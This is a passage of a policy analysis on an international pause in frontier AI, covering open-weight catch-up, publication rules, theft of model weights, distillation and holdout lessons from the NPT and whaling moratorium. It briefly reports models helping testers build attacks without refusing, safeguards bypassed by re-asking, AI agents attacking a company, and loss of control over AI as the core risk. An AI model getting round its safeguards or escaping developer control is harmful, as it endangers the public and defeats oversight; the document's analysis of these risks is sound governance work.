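Lambert describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep moving ahead, which a pause would stop. Epoch's central estimate of the average gap in early 2026 is 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Moonshot gained almost 17 points in the year to July. At that pace, it would close a gap of 8 points in just under six months and a gap of 11 in just under eight. At half that pace, it would take between eleven and sixteen months. The open-weight developers would then catch up between mid-2027 and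 the spring of 2028.

The followers might not slow down much before that date. The paused companies would still be selling access to their best models, so the followers would know what was possible and could study how those models behave. Some could also train on the models' answers, unless the owners managed to prevent it.

Recent Chinese delays suggest that the slower pace is still realistic. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes Zhipu missing its November target for GLM-5.5, which may now arrive in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027. Because the delays come both from American companies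 making their models' answers harder to copy and from Washington restricting rented chips, they don't show how much either measure alone would slow the followers.

Once the open-weight developers caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from. They would have to find each improvement themselves, and run the experiments that fail along the way, with a small fraction of the compute that American laboratories have. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to copying and credits changes in the model's design. It also claims to have raised its computing efficiency by 250%. If those claims are even roughly right, the company could keep improving its models without a leader to follow, though more slowly. The open-weight developers could also build on each other's releases. Chip controls might also slow them less than before, since Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is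 moving to Huawei's chips.

It is less certain that open-weight developers would keep publishing their models. A developer that is behind can win users by giving its model away, but a leader would lose its head start by doing so. Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had opened its top line of models. Three months later it released a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only and announced no plan to publish the weights. Other developers may also keep their best models closed once they reach the frontier.

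If open-weight developers kept publishing their models during a pause, the paused companies could download each new one the day it appeared. A developer outside the pause would then have little chance of building a lasting lead, which is the main fear about competitors. But the risk of misuse would grow, because everyone else could download the models too.

### Does publication speed up a race or slow it down?

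Open releases greatly increase the number of people who could undermine an agreement. Negotiators could list the closed frontier developers by name, but nobody knows who has downloaded a given model. Most groups with the chips and skill to train a published model further would lack the money or interest to push it past the agreed limit, but an agreement fails if one succeeds. If 1,000 such groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

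Gan's model of racing laboratories gives a reason to think publication could have the opposite effect. Gan assumes that every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities at once, so they all work from the same frontier.

When each discovery moves all laboratories forward together, both reasons for racing disappear. No laboratory can get ahead, and speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. Each laboratory also has to take more of the danger into account. It can finish sooner only if they all do, so it weighs the whole industry's added danger against the time it saves.

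The racing hurdle is the minimum amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. It falls from 8.3% with three laboratories to 0.25% with any number of laboratories. The three would slow down exactly as much as under a common rule on speed, with the same 6% risk of catastrophe. If the prize for speed were removed but findings stayed private, the risk would fall only to 12%.

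Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this:

- They come late. In his calibration, a six-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 1.6.
- Laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read whatever domestic laboratories publish, and the model leaves this out.

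Releasing a model's weights also falls short because it doesn't disclose the developer's findings. Rivals can run the model, but they may still have to work out how the developer made it.

Publication in the thought experiment is also one-sided, because the closed leaders keep their methods secret while the developers behind them publish. The releases therefore help the followers catch up without ending the contest among the leaders. The catastrophe Gan considers is a loss of control over AI, so his result doesn't count the harm people could do with a model that anyone can obtain. His argument is a good one for sharing research among the members of an agreement, but it gives much less support to releasing the strongest models to everyone while only some developers hold back.

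### Releases below the limit

An agreement that limits how capable a model may be also needs a rule on whether members can publish models below the limit. Allowing all of them would be simplest, but somebody could train a published model past the limit. Requiring published models to score some margin below the limit would reduce that risk. If the limit were 162.5, the score of Claude Fable 5, and further training could add nine points, as it did for DeepSeek, members could publish models that score up to about 153. This would permit GLM-5.2, which scores 152.0, but not Kimi K3, which scores 157.3 and is already public. The right margin may be smaller today, because much of DeepSeek's gain came from teaching the model to reason at length before answering, and the leading models have already had such training.

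Members could also agree to wait before releasing open-weight models. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally strong models without working safeguards. An agreement could guarantee defenders, say, a year. That year would be more useful during a pause, because the closed models would not be gaining new hacking abilities in the meantime.

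Whichever rule they chose, governments would have to test models before publication, since they couldn't undo a mistake afterwards. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Testers should also assume that safeguards will fail. Kimi K3 helped British and American testers develop attacks without refusing, The Decoder reports, and when DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers only had to ask again.

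Open developers and their supporters reply that limits on publication would leave a few companies in control of AI. Xinhua makes this case against closed American models and presents Chinese ones as affordable tools for poorer countries. Xinhua is a state agency promoting national companies, but AISI also recognises that open models have real benefits, because users can keep their data private and no provider can alter or withdraw the model.

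Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, and he says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could accept a limit with a margin. GLM-5.2 would fall just below the limit in the example, so Hugging Face could still have used it.

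A right to publish older models might persuade some states to join an agreement. After the June cut-off, South Korea and France have good reason to doubt any American promise of continued access to a closed model. If they had the chips, they could run a model they had already downloaded without relying on such a promise.

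## Stolen weights and copied outputs as routes to the frontier

An outsider that cannot download a frontier model may still be able to steal its weights. These carry the result of the whole training run, whereas most industrial secrets are of limited use without a factory. A thief with ASML's drawings, for example, would still have to build a lithography machine. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief can skip the chips, data and research needed to reproduce a model's weights. The files come to a few terabytes. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice.

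### What a thief still lacks

To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, and RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. Chips are the bigger constraint. One copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 needs about 40 H100s. At $40,000 each, these would cost roughly $1.6 million, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. A state that wanted the model for its army, intelligence services and companies would need thousands of copies. All the Chinese laboratories together have roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 9,500 copies if they used the chips for nothing else.

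The thief also has no instructions for building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen methods. Weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a better training method supplies no model but can improve every one the thief builds afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

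An outsider that steals only a model's weights therefore tends to get a single jump in capability, while one that steals the methods can become a lasting rival. An outsider with both could do better still, and might not need a frontier-sized cluster. The further training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would take only about $8 million worth of chips, though a similar gain on today's leading models would probably cost more.

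A thief who stole a model that can speed up AI research, as Anthropic's models already do, could use it to rediscover its owner's methods and would need fewer researchers. The thief probably wouldn't match Anthropic's pace, because finding better methods takes many experiments, as Anthropic stresses, and chips running the stolen model can't be used for them. The theft would help most where chips are plentiful and researchers are scarce, as may soon be the case in the UAE.

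### Five security levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually stop. The last column gives the upper limit for each kind of operation, excluding equipment and access the attackers already have.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of the operation |
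|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

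Insiders belong with the syndicates because stopping them takes a similar effort, although they have far less money and much better access.

Theft would appeal to a state because it could cost far less than training a frontier model. The chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about 600 times as much as a $10 million operation, and RAND thought the top states could carry out more than 100 operations of that size a year.

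SL3 requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires weights not being used to serve customers to stay on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop a state, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

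### How secure the developers are

The leading developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to Lisa Thiergart in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

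Anthropic fixed thousands of internal security and other problems this autumn, which gives some idea of how much remained to be done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers may already take the basic precautions, but they say the two highest levels of protection could require new buildings, vetted staff and several years of preparation. If these assessments are right, most developers can keep out ordinary hackers but not a determined intelligence agency.

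By 2024 RAND knew of at least one permanent leak of a leading model, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, Mistral's in January 2024. Neither leak proves that a foreign agency could steal a leading laboratory's weights. But known cases don't reliably indicate how many thefts have occurred, because state intruders often go undetected for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

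### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets an outsider copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. The copier asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's rules.

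In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and also collected inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. It said it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, but the post describes the evidence without including the underlying records.

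None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Moonshot has since denied that Kimi K3, a later model, owes its performance to copying. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google have also condemned this kind of distillation. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on it. Anthropic also cites the copying as a reason for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

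A rough calculation suggests that distillation can add to a developer's own training but can't replace it. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 1,000 words, they would total about 80 gigabytes of text. RAND mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 10 terabytes, over a hundred times as much. A developer that copies outputs must therefore already have a capable model and the chips to train it further. Anthropic also says that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute.

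How much ability the copier gains is harder to establish. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to learn from. That implies a benefit of roughly half a year, but the figure covers every way of learning from those models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the techniques that helped DeepSeek compete with about a tenth of the usual compute, but they don't separate its effect from the rest. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding and fell far behind them at hacking. Its developer could have produced those uneven results by copying selected skills, or equally by putting more work into coding.

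A pause would reduce what copiers could gain. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. During a pause there would be no new model to switch to, and distillation would help outsiders less as they caught up. Members would still want to slow distillation, because it lets outsiders catch up sooner. They could verify their customers' identities and share information about suspicious accounts. Cutting off all non-members would prevent more copying, but it would break the promise of continued access that might persuade many states to join.

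### Theft during a pause

In a race, a stolen model soon falls behind the leading models unless the thief can improve it. During a pause, it would remain as good as anything the members had. A thief that kept buying chips could also run more copies each month, making the model more useful as the pause went on.

The temptation to steal weights depends on how far behind an outsider is. One that could catch up on its own in eight months would save all eight by stealing the weights on the first day, but only two by stealing them after six months. An outsider five years behind would still save four years if it stole them after a year. If it had the necessary chips, theft could quickly make it a competitor, so members can't judge that danger by the quality of the outsider's own models.

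Theft by a member could be just as damaging. In Gan's example of a pause between two powers, the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, which gives the leader time to notice cheating. If the follower stole the leader's weights, it would catch up as soon as it installed them. Inspectors looking for large training runs wouldn't detect this, because the follower wouldn't have trained anything. An agreement would therefore have to ban the possession and use of stolen models as well as unauthorised training.

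Each additional developer that holds frontier weights gives thieves another target. The next table shows the chance of at least one theft during a two-year pause if each developer starts with an independent 10% risk a year. The 10% is an assumption, and the real risks would not be independent, because developers use much of the same equipment and software.

| Developers with frontier weights | Risk stays at 10% a year | Risk falls to 5% in the second year | Risk is already 5% when the pause begins |
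|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 34% | 27% | 19% |
| Five | 65% | 54% | 40% |
| Ten | 88% | 79% | 64% |

On these assumptions, security work does much more good if developers finish it before the pause. Having two developers instead of five reduces the risk slightly more than halving each developer's risk from the start would.

A pause should make strong security easier to accept. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would slow research, such as limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A company that has stopped training stronger models loses less by accepting such limits. It could also take unreleased models offline, although the models it still sells have to stay in use and are harder to protect. Given where most developers seem to be, a one-year pause would probably be too short to reach SL5, but it might be enough for many of them to complete SL3 and begin the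 slower work that SL4 requires.

Methods could leak more easily during a pause than before it, because some researchers who know them might lose their jobs or grow bored, and an outsider could hire them. Barnett and Scher cite the precedent of programmes that paid former Soviet scientists to stay out of nuclear weapons work. Members of a pause could likewise fund safety research to keep their best people employed.

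### A common security standard

The main reason for a common standard is that a thief can choose the least protected copy. If four companies reach RAND's SL4 and a fifth stays at SL2, an outsider can steal a frontier model from the fifth, and the other four companies' spending on security will have done little for the agreement. A reasonable rule might require any company with a model near the limit to reach SL3 before the pause begins and SL4 by a fixed date. RAND did not intend its levels as a compliance regime, so members would have to turn them into requirements that inspectors could check.

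The standard should cover methods as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its methods at level two if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights. This would be a poor choice for an agreement that leaves China outside. China already has enough chips to train large models, so stolen methods could help it go beyond the level where the members had stopped.

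Barnett and Scher raise the objection that tight security may do harm by stopping countries from seeing what their rivals are doing. Trust between rival governments may rest partly on espionage, and a government that could no longer see inside its rival's laboratories might assume the worst. Agreed inspections could replace some of that knowledge, and inspectors could examine chips and records of their use without handling the weights.

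The governments that would have to enforce the standard are also among the most likely thieves. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, according to figures RAND collected. The United States and China could each protect their own companies while trying to steal from the other's. They could promise not to steal, but neither could easily verify the other's promise. It would be more practical to let inspectors check which models run in each country's largest data centres, because a state that stole a model would need thousands of chips to make much use of it.

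## Holdout states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the whaling moratorium

Two older restraint agreements have had holdouts for decades. Almost every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. Norway, Iceland and Japan have resumed commercial whaling, even though the International Whaling Commission has set commercial catch limits at zero since the mid-1980s. Neither agreement has collapsed, but only some of the reasons would apply to a pause in frontier AI.

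### The nuclear bargain

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

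In return, all members promise to share civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible and to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. The nuclear states also promise not to help anyone else build a bomb. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British security think tank BASIC, adds that the treaty rests on collective security among the non-nuclear states. A government that gives up the bomb wants its neighbours to do the same, and the treaty lets it see that they have.

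The treaty does not recognize a state that armed after its cut-off date as a nuclear-weapon state. India could therefore join only by giving up its weapons, unless the treaty were amended, which would require the approval of all five nuclear members. An AI agreement that let today's frontier states keep their models and forbade everyone else to catch up would face the same complaint from the first state to catch up.

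### Three states that never joined and one that left

Early refusals often turned out to be temporary. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the roll call the IAEA printed with the text. Of these 25 states, which included France, Brazil, Argentina, Spain and Saudi Arabia, only India is still outside the treaty. France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

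India objected that the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest. It also had a nuclear-armed rival, China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 and tested weapons openly in May 1998.

Pakistan voted for the treaty but never signed it. It began its bomb programme after losing a war with India in 1971, and tested nuclear weapons within weeks of India's 1998 tests. Pakistani governments have said for decades that they would sign if India did, so India's refusal to join helped to keep Pakistan out.

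Israel built a reactor at Dimona with French help and probably had its first nuclear weapons by about 1967, though it has never admitted having them. Under a 1969 understanding with the United States, Israel kept quiet about its arsenal and Washington stopped pressing it to sign the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports more construction near Dimona in 2025 that could be related to the weapons.

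North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. Inspectors found in 1992 that its declared plutonium didn't match their samples, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

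Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, which is probably why official counts of the treaty's parties differ. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives 191, while Wan's *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives 190.

| State | Standing under the treaty | First nuclear test | Estimated warheads |
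|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | 1974 | 180 |
| Pakistan | Never signed | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | Never signed | None confirmed | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 2006 | 60 |

The first three estimates are for early 2025 and North Korea's is for January 2026. The four arsenals add up to about 500 warheads, or 4% of SIPRI's estimate of 12,187 worldwide. Russia and the United States hold most of the rest.

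### Supplier controls and the exemption for India

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries that it would use them peacefully. In response, seven exporting governments formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common export rules in 1978. These rules could cover France, one of the seven, even though it had not joined the NPT. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which shut out India, Pakistan and Israel.

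The controls left India's power stations short of uranium in the 2000s but didn't stop its weapons programme. Pakistan got round them. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company in the Netherlands, went home in 1975 with stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought the parts from European firms a few at a time, and China helped too. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A holdout can therefore become a supplier, and an AI outsider would find it easier to pass on a model than Khan did to ship centrifuges.

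The United States rarely kept punishing a holdout state once it needed that state's help. It cut aid to Pakistan in 1979, restored it in 1981 to gain Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. It imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, then lifted most of those that remained in 2001 because it again wanted Pakistani help in Afghanistan. It never imposed similar penalties on Israel.

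India eventually gained much of what the treaty offers its members without joining it. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the inspection rule, which let it import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

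The exemption gave inspectors access to more Indian nuclear plants, but imported fuel left India free to use more of its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same exemption, didn't get it, and bought more reactors from China. The episode also suggested to other governments that a large enough country could stay outside the treaty for 38 years and still gain access to nuclear imports. The US government wanted India as a partner against China, and it will probably want favours from future AI holdouts too.

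### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with averting "a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states". Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

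It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. The forecasts of the 1960s mostly counted countries that would be able to build a bomb, and many of those turned out not to want one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to stop secret programmes. These alliances might have limited the number of nuclear states without any treaty. But the treaty gave the United States a rule to cite and the IAEA a right to inspect, and it is hard to see how inspectors would otherwise have got into so many countries.

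The same caution applies to AI. Up to about sixteen companies could have both the chips and a frontier model within two years, but they might not all build one even without an agreement. If only six would, it would be wrong to credit an agreement with stopping the other ten.

New nuclear states have also appeared at long intervals, so the other members had years to adjust to each one. xAI, by contrast, reached the AI frontier two years and four months after Elon Musk founded it.

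### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. The main dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran, and that Iran wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

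Even an agreed document would have been weak. The five nuclear powers had removed language urging them to start disarmament talks (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026), and the passages on North Korea's weapons had also been removed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February with nothing to replace it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 9,745 warheads in stockpiles for potential use in January, about 130 more than a year earlier. So the nuclear states are asking other countries to keep their commitments under the treaty while visibly neglecting their own.

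The most urgent problem is Iran, which is a member of the treaty. It had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks of June 2025, and a bomb needs about 90%. Inspectors have been unable to visit the key sites since, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and the UN agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In October a senior member of Iran's parliament said that parliament would examine leaving the treaty, which takes three months' notice, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Iran denies wanting a bomb and says it will meet its obligations as long as it remains a member.

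Iran has twice come under attack as a treaty member without a bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it left the treaty and built about 60 warheads. The difference has other causes, including North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, but a government comparing the two could easily conclude that leaving early and arming quickly is safest.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, and no state except North Korea has tried to leave it. Chatham House still calls its record on proliferation impressive and notes that Washington and Moscow worked together to get an agreed document at the 1985 review conference, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The next review conference is in 2031. So far, the treaty's leading members have strained the regime more than the holdouts have.

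### The whaling moratorium and the right to object

Whaling states signed a convention in 1946 that created the International Whaling Commission to conserve stocks so that the industry could continue. The commission failed badly at first. In the early 1960s whalers were killing more than 70,000 whales a year and had to move from one species to the next as each became scarce. By the early 1980s the annual catch had dropped to somewhat over 10,000, mainly because fewer large whales were left and quotas had tightened.

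In July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, just above the required three-quarters majority. The Commission's membership had more than doubled in the previous decade, mostly through countries with no whaling industry, which in effect outvoted the whaling states. But the new limit bound only the whaling states that accepted it, because the convention lets any government exempt itself by objecting within a set period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected.

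The right to object weakened the moratorium vote but probably kept the Commission together. Without it, a whaling country would have had to close its industry or leave. Norway objected, stayed, and still reports its catches to the Commission.

The moratorium was supposed to be temporary. The Commission promised a full assessment of whale stocks by 1990, and in 1994 it accepted a cautious method for calculating safe quotas. It has never used the method to allow commercial catches. Many members had come to oppose whaling altogether, while the whaling states still thought they had agreed to a pause. This disagreement was the main reason Iceland and Japan left. An AI pause with a review date could break up in the same way if some members expected it to end once safety research had caught up and others wanted it to be permanent.

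### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Norway stopped its commercial hunt after the 1987 season and resumed it in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium. It hunts minke whales, a fairly small species that is plentiful in the north-east Atlantic. In 2024 its whalers caught only 415 of their quota of 1,157, because few Norwegians eat whale meat.

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982, but its parliament then decided by a single vote not to lodge a formal objection, so Iceland was bound by the ban. It left the Commission in 1992 and was readmitted in 2002, by 19 votes to 18, with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The drafters of an AI agreement would be wise to prevent states from leaving and rejoining to obtain an exemption they failed to claim at the start.

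Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s but used another exemption in the convention, which lets members kill whales for research. From 1987 it did so every year, mostly in the Antarctic, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan redesigned the programme and continued whaling. In September 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and Japan left on 30 June 2019.

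Japan's exit damaged the International Whaling Commission's standing but also reduced Japan's catch. In its last years as a member, Japan took around 600 whales a year under research permits. It now hunts only in its own waters and takes about 300. It lost the research exemption by leaving, and commercial whaling in the Antarctic would have been much harder to defend legally.

| Country | How it is exempt | Recent commercial catches |
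|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection lodged in 1982 | 581 minke whales in 2022, 507 in 2023, 415 in 2024 |
| Iceland | Reservation made on rejoining in 2002 | 148 fin whales in 2022, 24 in 2023, none in 2024 |
| Japan | Left the Commission in 2019 | About 300 whales a year of several species, including 30 fin whales in 2024 |

The three countries together caught roughly 700 whales in 2024, well under a tenth of the catch just before the moratorium. (Indigenous communities in several countries also hunt whales for food, with the Commission's permission.) Weak demand has helped keep the catch low. If whale meat were as profitable now as whale oil was in the 1930s, Norway would presumably use its whole quota and other countries would want an exemption too.

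### What American trade threats achieved

Two American laws gave the moratorium some force. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allows the president to ban fish imports from a country whose people undermine an international fishery agreement. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the government to cut such a country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

The threat of American sanctions worked first on countries outside the International Whaling Commission. In 1978 the United States formally named Chile, Peru and South Korea as whaling outside the Commission's rules, and all three had joined by the end of the next year. The threat then worked on Japan, whose fish catch in American waters was worth far more than its whaling. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to apply the sanctions. Conservation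 groups sued to make the government apply them, but the Supreme Court upheld the deal by five votes to four. The Soviet Union lost half of its fishing rights in American waters in 1985 and stopped commercial whaling two years later.

The United States then lost its leverage over Japan because it had been reserving more and more of its fish for its own fleet. By about 1988 it had little left to take away from Japan, which had already begun its research hunt. When Norway resumed whaling in 1993, the Clinton administration declared that sanctions would be justified but imposed none. Later administrations did much the same with Iceland. The United States has never banned imports from a country over whaling.

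American threats succeeded when the target had something specific to lose that it valued more than whaling. Access to chips might give AI suppliers similar leverage, and more of it than access to fishing gave Washington. But a government that thinks frontier AI will decide its economic and military future will not give it up as readily as Japan gave up commercial whaling. A supplier that had already sold the chips would also have lost its leverage, as Washington had after 1988.

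### How the holdouts compare

| Feature | Whaling | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to members | Small: fewer whales | Serious: threats to neighbours, sales to other states | Possibly severe: accidents, misuse or a lasting lead |
| Visibility | Mostly high | Tests are obvious; enrichment and warheads are easier to hide | Large data centres are visible; what they are training is not |
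| Need for members' inputs | Little, though Iceland needs Japanese buyers | High at first, lower later | High for most states, lower for China |
| Can one holdout defeat the purpose alone? | Not at present catches | It can start a war, but it doesn't make the other members arm | Possibly |

The share of an activity that holdouts account for is a poor guide to how much they matter. The whaling holdouts take well under a tenth of the pre-moratorium catch, which is reassuring because a whale population can replace a small loss each year. The nuclear holdouts own only 4% of the world's warheads, but a single warhead can destroy a city. AI looks more like the nuclear case. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, yet China's best models are only six to nine months behind the American ones.

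Detecting violations has depended more on inspection than on the nature of the activity. Whaling uses large ships and produces meat for sale, yet the Soviet Union, a member throughout, hid roughly 180,000 kills from the Commission in the decades after the Second World War. This secret catch was many times larger than the open catches of Norway, Iceland and Japan in recent decades. Cheating became much harder once member countries began putting observers on each other's ships in 1972. Similarly, a signatory that secretly trained a model could harm an AI agreement more than a non-signatory whose data centres other countries were watching.

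### Whether either lesson carries over to AI

The whaling regime survives its holdouts because the damage they do is proportional to their catch, which is small. If each AI project added a small, separate chance of disaster, a pause with one holdout would similarly remove most of the danger. But births replace the whales that holdouts kill, whereas nothing would offset the risk from an AI holdout, which would accumulate for as long as its project continued. The holdout would also have a strong incentive to expand. Whalers outside the moratorium face a shrinking market, while an AI developer outside a pause would attract customers who wanted better products than the members could sell.

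The nuclear regime survives for different reasons. The NPT aims to limit how many states have nuclear weapons, so a tenth nuclear state would be a partial failure, and the treaty would still restrain the others. The strongest members also kept their own weapons, so they could deter new nuclear states. North Korea may have 60 warheads, but it knows that using one would provoke retaliation.

A pause in AI would lack both protections. If its purpose is to prevent anyone from building a model that its developers can't control, one such model would mean complete failure. Deterrence wouldn't help much, because it discourages deliberate attacks, and losing control of a model would be an accident. The members also wouldn't have anything stronger than the holdout's newest system, because they would have stopped developing their own. They could keep chips and staff ready to resume training quickly,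 which might discourage an outsider that hoped for a lasting lead, but not one that underestimated the danger.

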